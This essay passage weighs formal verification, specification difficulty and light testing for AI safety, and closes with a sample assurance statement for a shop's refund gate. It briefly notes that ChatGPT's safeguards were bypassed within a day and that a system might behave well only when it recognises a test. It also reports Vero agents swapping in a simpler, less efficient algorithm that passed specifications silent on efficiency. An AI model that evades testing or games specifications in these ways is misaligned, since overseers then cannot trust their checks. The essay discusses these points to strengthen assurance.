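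They think testing alone isn't enough when the stakes are this high, especially against adversaries. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. The guarantee they want could be absolute or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

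The position paper *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* makes a related case for combining language models with formal methods. In its main example, GPT-4o designed a car's locking system that let a driver lock the key inside. A model checker found the steps that led to this, and GPT-4o used them to correct the design. The example works well partly because "the key is never locked in the car" is an easy requirement to state. The paper concedes that people can't formalize every aspect of a system, particularly in unpredictable environments.

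### The case that nobody can write the specification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued the opposing view in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They held that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics, because programs keep changing, a small edit can have large effects, and the specifications of real programs are complex. Lipton returned to the problem of specifications in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), where he asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

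This objection is strongest in open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that verifies that each DNA sequence a customer orders has a risk of harmful use below a set bound. That would require a model of how molecules cause disease, and no existing model can reliably predict what a new virus would do to a human body. For a chatbot that must not mislead anyone, no one knows how to write even the specification, because the same true statement can inform one reader and mislead another. Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine's design wouldn't show that the machine in the laboratory matches it.

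The best reply is that an inaccurate world model can still be useful if it overestimates what can go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such a model, watching for signs that it no longer fits, and switching to a trusted backup system when it doesn't. They also expect partial successes, such as verified geofencing or remote shutdown, to be useful even if the larger plan fails. This reply is convincing where a safe fallback exists, as when a DNA company can refuse an order or a shop can pass a refund request to its staff. It is less convincing for an agent that advises people on anything they ask, because a cautious enough model might block most of its useful answers.

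Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thinks it contained some excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts supported.

Both sides have since changed their positions slightly. Dalrymple originally directed Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme dropped plans to fund its own specialized AI models because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a far more modest goal than verified medical advice.

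His successor's 2026 plan, described by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, goes further in this direction. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". Citing the speed of AI progress and the politics, Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. It still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices. Ammann doesn't say that world models have failed, but precise specifications are easier to write for cybersecurity, so the change fits the sceptics' argument.

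In *Discussion About Proving—Again*, Lipton (2022) still holds to the main objection, describing the correctness of real systems as terribly complex and full of special cases, but he also asks whether there should be some middle ground.

### The case for light checks and tests

A third group would put most of the effort into easy checks that find real defects. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes moving in this direction after 12 years of work mainly on formal methods. He had helped build GPUVerify, which proves that programs for graphics processors are free of a certain kind of timing error. It handled most of the programs his team tried, but its performance was unpredictable. Simplifying a program sometimes made the proof much slower, often for no apparent reason.

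Donaldson then turned to fuzzing, running software on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. A student's fuzzer soon found more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics processors. A later tool found bugs in every combination of processor and driver that the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

Experiments with agents give this group some support. NOMOS caught unworkable rules with checks that need few resources, and most of the measured protection in Soteria and VeriGuard came from steps other than the proofs.

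Random inputs are easy to generate, but someone still has to know the right answer for each one. Donaldson's tools often avoid this problem with metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs get outputs that are related in the expected way. For example, raising the amount of a refund should never turn a "block" into an "allow". This test needs no specification, and it could catch a strange exception for refunds of exactly 777 dollars. But R passes it because R allows members refunds of any amount.

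The gap in P itself shows up when we test a different relation, that splitting a request into parts should not change how much the customer can get. P blocks a 400-dollar refund to a non-member but allows two 200-dollar refunds on the same order, so someone needs to ask the managers which limit they want.

The best argument against relying on light checks is that they give no guarantee about the bugs that remain, as Donaldson accepts. He also points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends partly on how reliable the software already was. An attacker may need only one remaining bug. Light checks are therefore a sensible first step for every action and may be enough for product suggestions, but not for irreversible payments to people who may be cheating.

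The three positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, ranging from low-effort tests to full proofs. The main disagreement is over high-stakes systems whose requirements nobody can yet state. Dalrymple and colleagues want to invest in making those requirements precise, and the sceptics doubt that this will work.

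### Finding proofs has become cheap

Until recently, one of the best arguments against proofs was how much work they took. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). It has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature later took around a person-year of new proof work. De Millo and colleagues predicted this difficulty when they wrote that verifying a changed program need not be any easier than verifying the original.

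Language models have changed this quickly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small kernel not designed for verification. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 is only 19, partly because the xv6 proof also covers the details of the processor. The length hardly matters to the researchers, since a proof checker verifies the proof and they don't have to read it.

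Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) at the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that run many tasks at once. The agent proved all of them without expert help, whereas earlier systems had proved only 12% to 48% of the mostly easier theorems in their own tests. Iris's original proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to a version of Iris in another proof language. De Moura reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI has translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct.

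Larger tasks are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, even in a version of the task where the code was already written. The missing proofs mostly required the agent to find facts that hold across a whole project and build many other proofs on them. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

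Donaldson expects language models to also be able to repair proofs when the code changes. If so, he says, the old argument about maintenance would be much weaker. He is less optimistic about fully automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model can't reduce the number of states in a system. The best models are also expensive to run, and not everyone has access to them.

### Knowing what to prove has not

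In all of these projects, people either had already decided what the agents should prove or worked hard to decide it. Kan and colleagues started from lemmas that experts had written. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof themselves and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Their main theorem also shows why the exact statement matters. Under the theorem, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a few listed errors. It doesn't have to print anything, so a kernel that never produced output would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does produce output. They haven't yet proved that one program can't leak data to another. They also found a bug in the formal description of the processor, which other people had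 written and which the proof relies on.

A specification can leave out something that its author took for granted. In five runs, Vero's agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new code was less efficient but met every specification, none of which mentioned efficiency. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but it can't detect a specification that is wrong but possible to satisfy.

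A proof checker can't catch such a mistake either, so Donaldson thinks that reviewing and testing specifications is more important than ever. His group did this for SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors. They wrote a small formal model of its rules and compared it with the official text, test suites, an existing checking program and expert opinions. Each disagreement revealed an error in at least one of them. Comparing P with the shop's past staff decisions is a smaller version of the same check.

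The cost objection is therefore much weaker for software with a short, stable specification, but the objection about specifications remains. Ammann, who supports formal methods, similarly writes that trust increasingly "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Finding the proof was never the expensive part for the refund rule, so the shop should spend its money on the specification and the assumptions.

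### A sample assurance statement

Once the shop has its evidence, someone should write down what it supports. Suppose the managers decide that the refund limits apply to the total for each order. Let s be the total already refunded on the order, and let the limit L be 500 dollars for members and 200 for everyone else. The gate should then satisfy

$$\text{allow} \Leftrightarrow P(x) \wedge s + \text{amount} \le L$$

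The statement should also name an event that would withdraw approval, and staff must be able to notice it. A payment with no matching approval works because anyone can recognize it, whereas "the rule turns out to be unsafe" is too vague. One such payment is enough, because it refutes an assumption on which the proof depends. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In the shop's safe mode, staff would decide every refund.

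| Part | Statement for the refund gate |
|---|---|
| Property | The gate allows a refund exactly when P allows it and the order's total, including this refund, stays within L. This covers whole-dollar refunds from 1 to 1,000 dollars, 0 to 365 days after delivery. |
| Evidence | A solver found no refund that the gate wrongly allows and none that it wrongly blocks. The same script still rejects the original rule R. Managers labelled 50 difficult cases without seeing the formula, including split refunds, and the gate agreed with all of them. Testers using the agent's permissions could not pay a refund outside the gate. |
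| Assumptions | The carrier's delivery data and the shop's membership data are correct. The gate checks and updates the total in one operation. The payment provider pays the approved amount exactly once. Only the gate can send refunds. |
| Not covered | Whether the agent proposes a fair amount within the limit, and what it promises customers in messages. |
| Approval ends if | The daily comparison finds one payment without a matching approval, one duplicate payment or one refund that took an order over its limit. Approval also ends if anyone changes the rule, the policy, the record's fields or the payment service, and after 90 days in any case. |
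| What happens then | The gate blocks all automatic refunds, and staff decide each request until someone has repeated the checks and renewed the approval. |
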